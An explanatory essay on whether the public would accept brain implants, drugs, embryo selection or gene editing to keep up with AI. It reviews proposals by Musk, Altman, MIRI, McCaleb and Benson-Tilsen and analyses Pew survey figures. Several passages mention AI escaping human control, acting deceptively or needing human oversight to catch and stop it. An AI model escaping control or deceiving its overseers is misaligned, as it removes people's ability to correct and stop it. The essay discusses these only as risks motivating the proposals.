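# Will the public accept cognitive enhancement to keep pace with AI?

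## What cognitive enhancement is and what counts as acceptance

Cognitive enhancement is a deliberate change to the body or brain of a healthy person, or of a future child, meant to improve mental abilities such as memory, attention, reasoning or the speed of learning. The methods range from prescription stimulants, which some students already take before exams, to brain implants and edits to an embryo's DNA, whose use for enhancement is still mostly at the planning stage. Bioethicists have debated these methods for decades, and some entrepreneurs and researchers now argue that people will have to enhance themselves to keep up with AI. Any such plan depends on public acceptance, and polls, sales figures and laws reflect different kinds of it.

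Definitions of cognitive enhancement vary. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues, 2023) also includes memory exercises and video games. These involve no drugs, surgery or genetic tests, so they raise few of the safety and consent worries that divide opinion on other kinds of enhancement. The question of public acceptance therefore mainly concerns the narrower meaning, a change to the body or brain itself.

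### One implant, two buyers

Neuralink, Elon Musk's neurotechnology company, makes a brain implant called the N1. A surgeon removes a coin-sized piece of skull, and a robot inserts 64 very fine threads into the brain. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes that record the activity of nearby nerve cells. Software detects the activity that goes with an intended movement and turns it into a computer command, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. The implant is still experimental. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (November 2026) that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies. The US Food and Drug Administration had also allowed a pivotal trial, according to the same report, and the results of such a trial can support an application to sell a device.

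Now suppose that a healthy office worker buys the same implant to get through her work faster. She has the same hole in her skull and runs the same risk of bleeding and infection. Therapy treats an illness or restores a lost ability, so the operation is therapy for the paralysed person but enhancement for the office worker. The device would currently help her little, because it turns intended movements into cursor movements and she can already use a mouse. Her purchase still counts as enhancement because the definition depends on her aim, not the result. Neuralink states both aims on its website, where it promises to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs "today" and to "unlock human potential tomorrow".

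The standard definition in bioethics is also based on how a technology is used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), enhancement is a way of using medical technologies, not a separate kind of technology. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races.

The border between treatment and enhancement is blurred in places. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a paper on the ethics of such drugs, sets out the objection that doctors diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) must choose a cut-off on a continuous scale of concentration, and could move it in either direction. Two students with nearly the same attention span can therefore take the same pill, one as treatment and the other as enhancement. Vaccines are also hard to classify, because they make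 healthy people more resistant to disease. DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, counts them as medical because their purpose relates to a disease. An implant for dementia would be harder to classify if it raised the patient's memory above the average for healthy people, which Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, think possible.

These puzzles matter less for measuring acceptance than how products reach the market. Developers nearly always introduce them as therapies, because that is what regulators approve, and healthy people then get hold of them, as happened with stimulants. So a rising number of patients with brain implants would show that the surgery had become routine, but not that healthy people wanted it.

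### The methods

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects a person to a computer by reading brain signals and sometimes sending signals back. Neuralink's implant has threads that enter the brain tissue, while other implanted designs rest on the brain's surface or lodge inside one of its veins. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) reviewed the safety record of all these designs in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* and judged it fragmented, with small patient groups and incomplete long-term follow-up. The best single record comes from BrainGate, an American trial in which 14 paralysed people received implants between 2004 and 2021. Investigators recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. About half of all the events were skin problems at the incision or around the connector that came through the scalp, and no implant had to be removed because of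 a deep infection.

Removing an implant does not restore the person to their original condition. Saver and Saver point out that removal can do more harm than insertion once the device is deep in sensitive tissue or has provoked an immune response, and that some people may carry a useless implant for life. The user bears nearly all of this risk, including the risk that the maker goes out of business or stops supporting the product. Implants can also fail while still in the body. According to Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, 85% of the threads in Neuralink's first recipient had slipped out of position about a month after surgery. Losing an implant that works can be distressing too. Zhao and Lin's *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses a woman who had to give up an implant that warned her of seizures, and who said she had lost a part of herself.

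Worn BCIs need no surgery and can be taken off. The most common kind is a headband or cap with electrodes that pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Some headsets also pass a weak current into the brain to try to sharpen concentration. The signal is much poorer than one from electrodes in contact with tissue. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, treats this as the central trade-off. The physical risk is small, though the effects of years of regular stimulation are unknown. The larger worry is who sees the data and who might require people to wear the headset. In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which calls for workplace use to be strictly voluntary, with a right to opt out at any time.

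Stimulant and wakefulness drugs are the enhancement method that healthy people already use. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate and amphetamine for ADHD, and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep in the daytime. The stimulants raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. A dose wears off within hours, or about a day for modafinil, so users who dislike the effect can stop unless they have become dependent. Grinschgl and colleagues list addiction among the dangers and report mixed evidence on whether the drugs improve healthy people's thinking. The user bears the medical risk, but classmates and colleagues may feel pressure to take the drugs too.

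Embryo screening means choosing among embryos on the basis of genetic tests. It requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic gives a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, collects them with a needle, fertilises them in a laboratory and, about five days later, takes a few cells from each embryo. A company reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up many small genetic effects to predict a trait such as heart disease risk or measured intelligence. The parents then decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. Screening determines which of several possible children is born rather than altering any of them, and the choice cannot be reversed after the birth. The woman takes on the medical risks of the hormones and the egg collection. The child, who could not consent, lives with the choice, including any unwanted trait that came with a high score.

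Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. The usual tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children from edited embryos, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. Editing for intelligence would be a much larger task, because thousands of DNA variants each contribute a tiny amount. Of all the methods, heritable editing puts the most risk on people who had no say, because a cut in the wrong place, or an edit that reaches only some of the embryo's cells, stays with the child for life and may pass to the child's descendants.

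Gene edits in adults do not pass to their children, and the person who consents also takes the risk. In 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, a blood disorder. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. Neurons cannot be removed and returned this way, so to change how an adult thinks, an editing tool would have to get past the barrier that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, then reach a large share of the neurons. Neurons last a lifetime, so the edits would be practically permanent.

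### Why cosmetic procedures belong in the evidence

Few healthy people have had the chance to buy a better memory, but many have paid to change their faces and bodies. Clinics worldwide perform tens of millions of cosmetic procedures a year, from wrinkle injections to operations under general anaesthetic. This is the largest record of people without an illness accepting pain, expense and medical risk for an improvement, and bioethicists treat cosmetic surgery as a textbook case of enhancement. Even so, it is not always kept separate from therapy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how cosmetic surgeons often justify their work as relief for psychological suffering, and how insurers want that diagnosis before they pay.

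Cosmetic procedures are an imperfect comparison for cognitive enhancement. A new nose is easy to see, whereas a slightly better memory is hard to notice and harder to prove. Some people who would gladly have eyelid surgery would also refuse brain surgery. But cosmetic procedures can still show how a market for altering healthy bodies grows, including who buys first, how quickly others follow, and how much early disapproval holds people back.

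### Three measures of acceptance

People use "acceptance" to mean at least three things. Approval means thinking that a product should be allowed. Willingness means saying that one would use it. Uptake means using it. Researchers do not always distinguish between them. Grinschgl and colleagues, for example, use "acceptance" of enhancement to mean willingness.

A survey's wording determines which of the first two it measures. Bard, Gaskell and colleagues (2018), in *Bottom Up Ethics*, gave respondents a short story about a student or an employee who tries a pill or a brain-stimulating device, then asked whether they would make the same choice in that person's position, on a scale from −5 to +5. They chose this question over one about approval because they expected it to make people engage more with the situation. The question still measures only what people say they would do.

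In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, a pollster asks everyone whether pharmacies should be free to sell healthy customers a new pill that sharpens memory, and 620 say yes. Asked whether they would take it themselves, 240 say yes. A year after the pill goes on sale, 50 people have tried it and 20 still take it. A newspaper could truthfully report acceptance as 62%, 24%, 5% or 2%, depending on which measure it used.

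The gaps have different causes. Many of the 620 believe that adults should decide for themselves but do not want the pill. Many of the 240 pictured a safe, cheap and effective product, then decided against the real one because of its monthly cost, the risk of insomnia or a spouse's disapproval. The smaller groups also do not fall entirely within the larger ones. Perhaps 12 of the 50 who tried the pill had told the pollster that they never would, and three had wanted a ban. They changed their minds when people at work started taking it. So uptake can exceed approval, and low willingness today does not rule out high uptake later.

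For some products, the number of people in a position to buy matters more than the number who approve. The same 620 people might approve of embryo screening as well as the pill, but at American rates a town this size has about 13 births a year, and roughly one in forty follows IVF. Even if every couple using IVF screened their embryos, the town would have only about one screened child every three years.

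Real figures on drugs that might improve thinking show a spread like the one in the invented town. Bard and colleagues cite a 2004 European survey in which about half of respondents approved of such drugs, a study of university students in which two in three said they would never use them, and estimates of actual student use that run from 5% to 35%. These figures come from different populations, so they cannot be subtracted from one another. The width of the last range is a reason for caution, since it depends on what each researcher counted as enhancement and how they asked.

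Uptake also means different things for different methods. In most surveys, someone who takes one modafinil tablet before a deadline and never again counts as a user. An implant is a longer commitment. According to the London hospital trust UCLH (2025), participants in the British trial of Neuralink's device are asked to do at least three research sessions a week, of about an hour each, until doctors deactivate or remove the implant.

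### What "keeping pace with AI" could mean

The level of public acceptance needed depends on what enhancement is meant to achieve, and "keep pace with AI" can refer to at least three aims.

One sense of keeping pace with AI is earning a living. A bookkeeper or programmer keeps pace if an employer still has reason to pay them when software does much of the same work. Enhancement would have to be very widely used to help most people in this way, and the benefit is uncertain. If every bookkeeper improves by a tenth, none of them gains on the others, and the improvement helps only if it closes some of the gap with software that gets better and cheaper every year.

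Another is understanding what AI systems do, well enough to make decisions about them as a patient, a manager or a voter. This is easier than matching the machine, because a person can follow the reasons for a recommendation without being able to produce it. But it applies to nearly everyone, because the decisions will affect nearly everyone.

The third aim is oversight, meaning that people can check the work of AI systems, notice when it is wrong or deceptive, and correct or stop the systems. Oversight may demand the most ability of the three aims, since overseers have to find mistakes in work that few people could have done, but it may also need the fewest people. If a few thousand volunteers were enough, most people's unwillingness to be enhanced would hardly matter. Public approval would still matter, because voters and legislators can forbid enhancement.

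## Proposals to keep pace with AI by enhancing people

People who propose enhancement as a response to AI disagree about who would need it. Some want most of humanity to connect to AI so that people in general keep up with it (the whole-public route). Others would enhance at most a few thousand adults, who would do the hardest research or oversight on everyone's behalf (the small-group route). A third group wants parents to have children of much higher ability, who would do that work as adults (the next-generation route).

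### Connecting the whole public

Elon Musk turned to brain implants because he feared AI. In interviews for Tim Urban's blog essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (Wait But Why, 2017), he recalled warning people for years with no effect. He worried that AI might escape human control, or that a few people might monopolise it. Since he could not stop the technology, he wanted as many people as possible to have power over it. He compared this to everyone coming from Krypton, Superman's home planet, in which case nobody's strength would be a threat.

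Neuralink's part in this is to speed up communication. In *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Musk estimated that a person puts out less than one bit of information per second, averaged over a day. An AI could communicate in terabits, or trillions of bits, so waiting for a human reply would be "like talking to a tree". His average includes sleep and silence, so it understates how quickly people talk when they have something to say, but speech and typing are certainly slow by a computer's standards. He thought implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in about five years. His argument runs roughly as follows:

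1. Companies will build AI far more intelligent than people, and nobody can stop them.
2. People will keep their influence only if many of them can use AI as an extension of their own minds.
3. Slow communication is the main thing that keeps people and AI apart, and an implant can speed it up.
4. Implants will become safe enough for healthy people in time.
5. *Acceptance, unstated:* most healthy people will then choose to have one.

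Musk touched on the fifth premise when he told Fridman that two people could exchange thoughts at high speed only if both wanted a Neuralink. Otherwise he treats safety as the obstacle. He said the company could consider aiming for augmentation once thousands of patients have used the device for years with minimal risk, though he also wants to give paralysed patients better-than-normal communication before then. In 2017 he told Wait But Why that people with no disability might be able to use the technology in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027, but the implant is still experimental. According to the news site Acts Social, Musk has also said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will arrive before implants that greatly augment intelligence. In that case the implants would come too late to help people control its arrival.

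Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a different argument. Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), wrote that superhuman AI was going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". He defined the merger loosely: people might put electrodes in their brains, or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". Only the electrodes would count as cognitive enhancement. His reasoning depends on rivalry between species:

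1. People will build AI more intelligent than themselves.
2. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict.
3. If people and machines form one team, there is no rival species.
4. *Acceptance, unstated:* nearly everyone joins the team.

Altman has since lowered his expectations on the last point. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted that many people would live much as they do now, while "at least some people" would probably decide to "plug in". This weakens the third premise, because a partial merger could leave merged and unmerged people in conflict.

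According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, Altman told journalists at a dinner that he "would definitely not sew something to my brain", but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT respond. Merge Labs, which he co-founded, is trying to build a brain-computer interface for people who feel the same way. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Its researchers plan to read brain activity with ultrasound, which travels centimetres into tissue without electrodes, and to put proteins into neurons that make their activity easier to detect.

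Mikhail Shapiro, one of the founders, said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* (2026) that the goal was a device "usable by as many people as possible". The founders would not explain how the proteins would get into the brain, but the most likely way is gene therapy, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per adult. Customers who refuse surgery might also refuse gene therapy. The founders expect the work to take many years.

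The investors' case does not depend entirely on people liking the product, because someone who gets an implant to keep a job counts towards uptake whatever they think of the technology. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley expects people to be "willing — and perhaps compelled" to augment their brains. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes a gentler version, in which brain-computer interfaces become a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

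Long before these companies existed, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). This is more a forecast than a plan. It assumes that AI reaches human level on schedule and keeps accelerating, and that people accept a merger with it within about 16 years of that point.

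Conduit, a start-up, trains AI models to turn brain signals into text, using recordings from outside the skull to avoid surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) described the future she hopes to build there. In her scenario, by 2027 she wears a headband that picks up her vague reactions to a chart and passes them to AI agents as instructions. By 2030 most users are content with the headband, though a good number choose implants for a clearer signal. By 2035 the devices also write to the brain, and AI feels like another limb. She argues that people will want to direct AI by thought, that enough recorded data will make the decoding work, and that people will accept a headband where they would refuse an implant ("Few people want a chip in their brain!").

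The second premise is the uncertain one. Bashkansky reports that the accuracy of Conduit's models rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each equal improvement needs several times as much data as the one before. She expects imperfect decoding to be useful because a language model can fill the gaps from context, as a phone uses a map to correct a poor GPS signal. Her 2035 scenario also requires writing to the brain, which the headband does not do. The headband, which people could easily accept, therefore offers only faster instructions, while faster thinking is supposed to come from a product that is harder to accept.

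### Enhancing a small group of researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the case for enhancing researchers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. The problem they want enhanced people to solve is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. On If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real insight from the feeling of it. Their argument has these steps:

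1. Building superintelligence is fatal unless someone has solved alignment first.
2. Today's researchers cannot solve it on the first critical try, and cannot reliably tell when a proposed solution is wrong.
3. An AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust with the task.
4. People somewhat more able than Einstein could solve it, and would keep ordinary human motives.
5. Governments halt frontier AI development, which gives these people years or decades to work.
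6. *Acceptance, partly stated:* capable people volunteer, and the public allows their enhancement and trusts them with the result.

The fifth premise is that a worldwide halt to AI must come before enhancement, which raises a much larger question of public acceptance. Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, because even brilliant researchers would not win a race against the whole industry. They add that people who dislike enhancement can still join them in shutting down AI companies, and argue afterwards about whether enhancement "should be illegal or subsidized". Their plan therefore needs enough public support for the halt, but no public enthusiasm for enhancement now.

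They leave open the method and the number of people to enhance. They write of both a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" and "a large number of upgraded researchers". The If Anyone Builds It page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, which invites scientists, funders and policymakers to get in touch, lists reading on both adult gene editing and embryos. If the adult methods fail, their proposal would rely on enhancing the next generation, which would take decades longer. They call the proposal one option among several and say it is very uncertain whether it would work.

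Jed McCaleb, a technology entrepreneur, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a halt. His essay *We have to Upgrade* (2023) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can:

1. AGI seems inevitable.
2. People as they are now will lose control soon after it arrives.
3. An AGI that keeps changing and is far more intelligent than people probably will not stay aligned.
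4. Even if it did, people are not wise enough to use that much power well.
5. People must therefore become superintelligent before they lose control, probably through BCIs.
6. *Acceptance, unstated:* people will agree to the upgrade as soon as it exists.

McCaleb thought the upgrade was about 15 years away and the loss of control about six, with wide margins of error on both. He did not say how many people should go first. A few upgraded researchers might be enough to keep AGI under control and aligned. But his fourth premise is about awful people doing awful things with powerful AI, and upgrading a few researchers would not make everyone else wiser, so his proposal starts with a small group and ends with the whole public.

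Ethics boards and funders have to accept research on enhancement before the public can accept or refuse a product. One commenter on the essay had begun a neuroscience doctorate to work on human enhancement, but left after concluding that academic institutions put many obstacles in the way of research on raising people above normal, as opposed to curing disease.

### Having more able children

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, of the Berkeley Genomics Project, worked on AI alignment before he turned to genetics. He favours what he calls reprogenetics, choosing or editing the genomes of future children. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets a goal of having many people whose mental ability is seven standard deviations above average. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that would be an IQ of about 205. Only one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance,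 and roughly 100 billion people have ever lived.

1. Surviving AGI requires solving problems that nobody alive can solve in the time available.
2. Scientists already know enough about genes and intelligence to choose a genome for much higher ability.
3. Biologists will learn to turn a cell with such a genome into a healthy baby.
4. Dangerous AGI does not arrive before the children grow up.
5. *Acceptance, stated:* many parents will want this, and the law will let them have it.

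The second premise rests on a calculation. Polygenic scores already explain more than 12% of the variation in people's IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. If a laboratory could produce a cell whose score is ten standard deviations above average, the expected gain in IQ would be a third of ten, or 3.3 standard deviations, which is 50 points.

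Fifty points is a huge gain, but it is less than half of the stated goal. A child of average parents would reach a level that roughly one person in 2,000 already reaches, so the rest would have to come from exceptional parents or better scores. The calculation also assumes that the link between score and IQ holds far beyond any score found in a living person, which nobody has tested.

Another reason for doubt is that natural selection would probably have already made any simple change to the brain that raised intelligence without drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy would have been a burden to people who often went hungry, but it is barely a problem for people with plenty of food. He also thinks that selection in a laboratory can be far stronger than it was in evolution.

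The third premise is the technical bottleneck. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active as an embryo develops. Nobody yet knows how to give an ordinary edited cell the right marks.

Benson-Tilsen personally ranks germline engineering, which changes the genome a child is born with, above every other method: "This is the way that will work". His overview includes a table of estimates, but he warns that he made up all the numbers in it. For gene editing in adult brains, his optimistic ceiling is two or three standard deviations, partly because much of the brain's development is already over. He thinks connecting two people's brains is worth trying. Linking distant regions within one brain might also help, but would probably take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than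 they record. He considers computer simulations of human brains too dangerous because a partial success could itself produce AGI. He dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces, cognitive drugs and brain training as "weaksauce".

If he is right, the methods the public would accept most easily are those that would help least. He concedes that germline engineering is the most politically contentious approach and that the baby cannot consent, but he still expects demand. Benson-Tilsen points out in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that millions of babies have already been born through IVF, and that reprogenetics would change little about the procedure for parents. Many parents would use nearly the same technology to prevent disease.

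Another reason he wants large numbers is that wisdom and persistence are much harder to measure than IQ, so parents could not easily select for them and would have to rely on chance. If one person in 1,000 had the right mix of other qualities, a programme would need 10,000 enhanced children to produce ten suitable adults. Far more than 10,000 parents would have to be willing, since many could not afford the procedure or would not complete it.

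### What each proposal requires

| Proposal | Who must accept | How many people | Gain in ability | Does it assume that AI development halts or slows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Neuralink | Healthy adults, after patients | Most people, by implication | Communication at up to a megabit per second or more | No; he thinks nobody can stop it |
| Altman, Merge Labs | Healthy adults, after patients | Everyone in 2017, "at least some" in 2025 | No figure | No |
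| Kurzweil | Adults in general | Humanity as a whole | Merger with computers | No |
| Conduit | People who use AI | Most AI users | Faster, richer instructions; faster thinking by 2035 | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI | Volunteers, plus a public that permits and trusts them | From a "crack team" to a large number of researchers | One or two steps beyond Einstein | Yes, a halt lasting years or decades |
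| McCaleb | Unstated; researchers first | Unstated | Superintelligence | No, but people must stay in control about nine years longer than he expects |
| Benson-Tilsen, Berkeley Genomics Project | Parents, plus legislators | Many, with open access | Goal of seven standard deviations; his calculation gives over three | Not strictly, but he wants a pause and calls the plan almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years |

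Proposals to enhance the whole public require the widest uptake and are the least specific about how much reasoning would improve. Musk's one firm figure is for the speed of communication. Proposals to enhance a small group or the next generation aim to raise intelligence itself and need far fewer users, but they depend on AI development being delayed long enough for them to take effect.

### Objections and replies

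Connecting a brain to a computer does not make the brain think faster. Another commenter on McCaleb's essay argued that the speed of human thought, not bandwidth, limits how well people can work with AI. The commenter added that an AI that wanted to help would understand ordinary speech very well, and that nobody should give an AI they distrust access to their brain. They thought the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. Even by Musk's own figures, someone with a megabit implant would still communicate a million times more slowly than an AI sending a terabit per second.

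Musk has a partial reply. He told Fridman that the brain spends much of its effort compressing ideas into a few words, which a faster connection could avoid. But he granted that compression may be healthy because it forces people to work out what matters, and he expected faster communication to be more verbose.

Musk's better reply is that people do not have to be fast, because their role is to supply the will. The cortex, the thinking part of the brain, is much more intelligent than the older limbic system, yet mostly serves that system's drives. An AI could serve a human in the same way. However, Musk says this only of a "benign scenario", and an AI that already aims to please people has mostly been aligned by other means. An implant would make such an AI easier to use, but would not be the reason it was safe. McCaleb, more modestly, agreed with his critics that upgrading people might not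 be possible in a way that mattered, but thought it offered some hope in a bleak situation.

Enhancement might also change what people want, or give more power to people with bad judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people, unlike any AI, would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. Their plan is to start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. They admit that a power grab is a reasonable fear. Their reply works better for a hand-picked team than for enhancement sold to the general public.

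Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), considers enhancement sold to the general public, since he thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification and "X-risk" for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe.) He compares a gain in intelligence without a gain in wisdom to a three-year-old with an adult's strength. He also warns that the first users might be unusually reckless or overconfident, because more cautious people would have stayed away. Persecution could make them more antisocial. Public disapproval would therefore delay enhancement, and it could also select for users who are less suited to the work.

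A commenter on that essay doubted that a lack of intelligence was the problem, estimating that millions of living people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Benson-Tilsen tentatively replied that he still expected enhancement to be valuable, but thought the comment showed how much upbringing and other traits would matter.

The last objection is that enhanced people might speed up AI. Money and status already draw clever people into AI companies, and enhanced people could follow. Benson-Tilsen explains why their extra brainpower might help AI research more than alignment research or regulation. AI research depends heavily on new ideas, and many people can work on it in parallel. Alignment research is harder to divide up and offers fewer ways to test ideas. Regulation takes time, patient explanation and political will, and greater intelligence does little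 to speed it up.

Benson-Tilsen had already set out his replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). The simplest is a reversal test. Almost nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so he concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the danger. The test is weaker than it seems, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them. He lists this counterargument himself in the second essay.

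He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do, because a dangerous AI is easier to build than a safe one. He adds that companies would have less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, though he has since called this effect "presumably not very large" because many developers want money or status.

The halt to AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would answer part of the objection by closing the laboratories that enhanced people might join. Some risk would remain because, although governments can find and regulate large data centres, Benson-Tilsen notes that people can do the more speculative research on ordinary computers. He expects enhanced minds to speed up that research most.

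## Opinion surveys on brain implants and drugs

Musk's and Altman's proposals depend on healthy adults in general choosing to connect their brains to a computer, and neither man offers evidence that they would. Pollsters and psychologists have surveyed people about this for years, but they have measured approval and willingness rather than actual use, and most respondents were judging products they had never seen.

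### Brain chips in the United States

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021 about a computer chip in the brain that would let healthy people process information more quickly and accurately. Of these, 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea and 31% were not sure. Asked whether they would want the implant themselves, 20% said yes and 78% said no.

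More people wanted a chip than thought chips would be good for society, the reverse of the pattern in the hypothetical town. The wording probably explains much of this, since someone can doubt that widespread use would be good and still think people should be free to buy a chip. But the gap also means at least 7% of adults would want an implant without being convinced that its spread would be good. Some of them may have wanted one to keep up with competitors. Six in ten respondents expected most people to feel pressure to get a chip once chips were common.

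About 62% of respondents thought that widespread use of brain chips would definitely or probably make people more productive at work, and 59% expected more innovation and problem-solving, though only about one in ten were definite about either. Fewer respondents, 24%, expected chips to improve people's decisions, while 31% expected worse decisions and 42% expected no change. If most respondents are right about decisions, chips would improve the oversight of AI only a little, because overseers would think faster but judge no better.

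Safety worried people most. About eight in ten (78%) thought people would use the chips before the health effects were fully understood. About half expected hackers to get at users' information "a lot" of the time, and about half expected unwanted changes to the brain as often. Most (83%) wanted the chips tested more strictly than existing medical devices. Musk wants to offer implants to healthy people after years of safe use in patients, and stricter testing would make him wait longer. Views on regulation in general split by party. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 64% worried that the government would not go far enough, while 62% of Republicans and Republican leaners worried that it would go too far.

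Respondents were far more supportive of the same device as a treatment. Pew found 77% in favour of implants that help paralysed people move and 8% against, and 64% in favour of using them for age-related mental decline. Support was lower for uses without a medical purpose. Opinion on turning thoughts into text was almost evenly divided (32% for, 34% against). More people opposed searching the internet by thought (42%) than favoured it (25%), and this was the use closest to Altman's wish to think a question and have ChatGPT respond.

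These answers are five years old. Pew collected them a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before Neuralink's first implant in a person. Only 37% of respondents had heard anything about the idea. Pew described the benefit as faster thinking and did not mention keeping up with AI. Someone who now fears losing a job to software might answer differently, but it is hard to say in which direction, because the same fear could make them trust technology companies less.

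### Sex, religion and age

Women were more opposed than men to widespread use of the chips. Among women, 61% called it a bad idea and 6% a good one, compared with 50% and 20% of men. Opposition also rose with religious commitment, which Pew measured by how important religion was to people and how often they attended services and prayed. Among highly committed people, 68% thought the chips a bad idea and 7% a good one. Among those with low commitment, 44% thought them a bad idea and 20% a good one, and most of the rest were unsure.

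Pew also asked people to choose between two descriptions of widespread use. 63% said that it "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", and 35% said it is no different from other human attempts at self-improvement. Among highly religious people, 81% chose the first description, as did 79% of white evangelical Protestants, while 61% of atheists chose the second.

Religious objections do not explain all the resistance. People with low religious commitment were almost evenly divided on whether chips meddle with nature, yet no more than a third of them wanted one. No more than a third of men, women or people who already knew something about the idea wanted one either. After Pew controlled for religion, education and sex, the youngest adults were about as likely as the oldest to want an implant, so there is little reason to expect acceptance to rise simply because younger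 people replace older ones.

These numbers are poor for the whole-public route but more than enough for the small-group route, because 20% of American adults is roughly 50 million people. Most of them would be unsuitable or would back out, but if only one in 10,000 took part, there would still be 5,000 volunteers. The obstacle for a small group is the 56% who dislike the idea, since they can vote for politicians who would ban it.

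### Did opinion fall between 2016 and 2021?

Pew had already asked 4,726 adults about brain chips in March 2016, and UPI reported that 32% wanted one and 66% did not. The 2021 figures were 20% and 78%, so it looks as if more than a third of those who wanted one changed their minds in five years.

Pew does not conclude that Americans became less willing to have a brain chip, because it changed the question between the two surveys. In 2016 it asked about a surgically implanted chip for a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information". In 2021 it asked about an implant that would allow people to process information better. The 2016 version promised a larger improvement and included concentration, which many people would like to improve. It also mentioned surgery, which presumably deterred some respondents. The first difference would raise the 2016 figure and the second would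 lower it, but nobody can say how much each one mattered without asking both versions at the same time. The drop of 12 points could be a real change of opinion, an effect of the wording, or both. The safe conclusion is that about two-thirds or more of Americans declined a brain chip in both surveys.

UPI reported that 34% of respondents to the 2016 survey thought elective cosmetic surgery was "taking technology too far". Cosmetic surgery has a large market despite such objections, but about twice as many respondents, 69%, were worried about brain chips.

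### How "more acceptable" became "willing"

In a 2021 Pew survey, 59% of respondents said widespread use of brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, while 31% said this would make no difference and 9% said it would make the chips less acceptable. Similarly, 53% said the chips would be more acceptable if doctors could implant them without surgery.

Vanian soon reported the first of these results differently. The Fortune article *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* began with the claim that six in ten Americans were open to getting a brain chip themselves, provided it had an off switch.

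The 59% of adults who told Pew that a brain chip would be more acceptable if it could be switched on and off did not necessarily want one. Someone who would rate the chip one out of ten without a switch and three out of ten with one belongs to that group, and would still refuse it. The question was also about widespread use, not the respondent's own brain. In total, 22% of adults either wanted a chip for themselves or skipped the question about wanting one. Even if all of them were among the 59%, at least 37% of adults called a switchable chip more acceptable while not wanting a chip for themselves.

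Vanian made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction, writing that 78% of respondents "oppose" chips for improving thinking, when they had only said they would not want one. The article is more careful later, where Alec Tyson of Pew explains that people are more open to a technology they can control, and Vanian adds that nobody can turn existing implants off like a smartphone.

### Implants and worn devices

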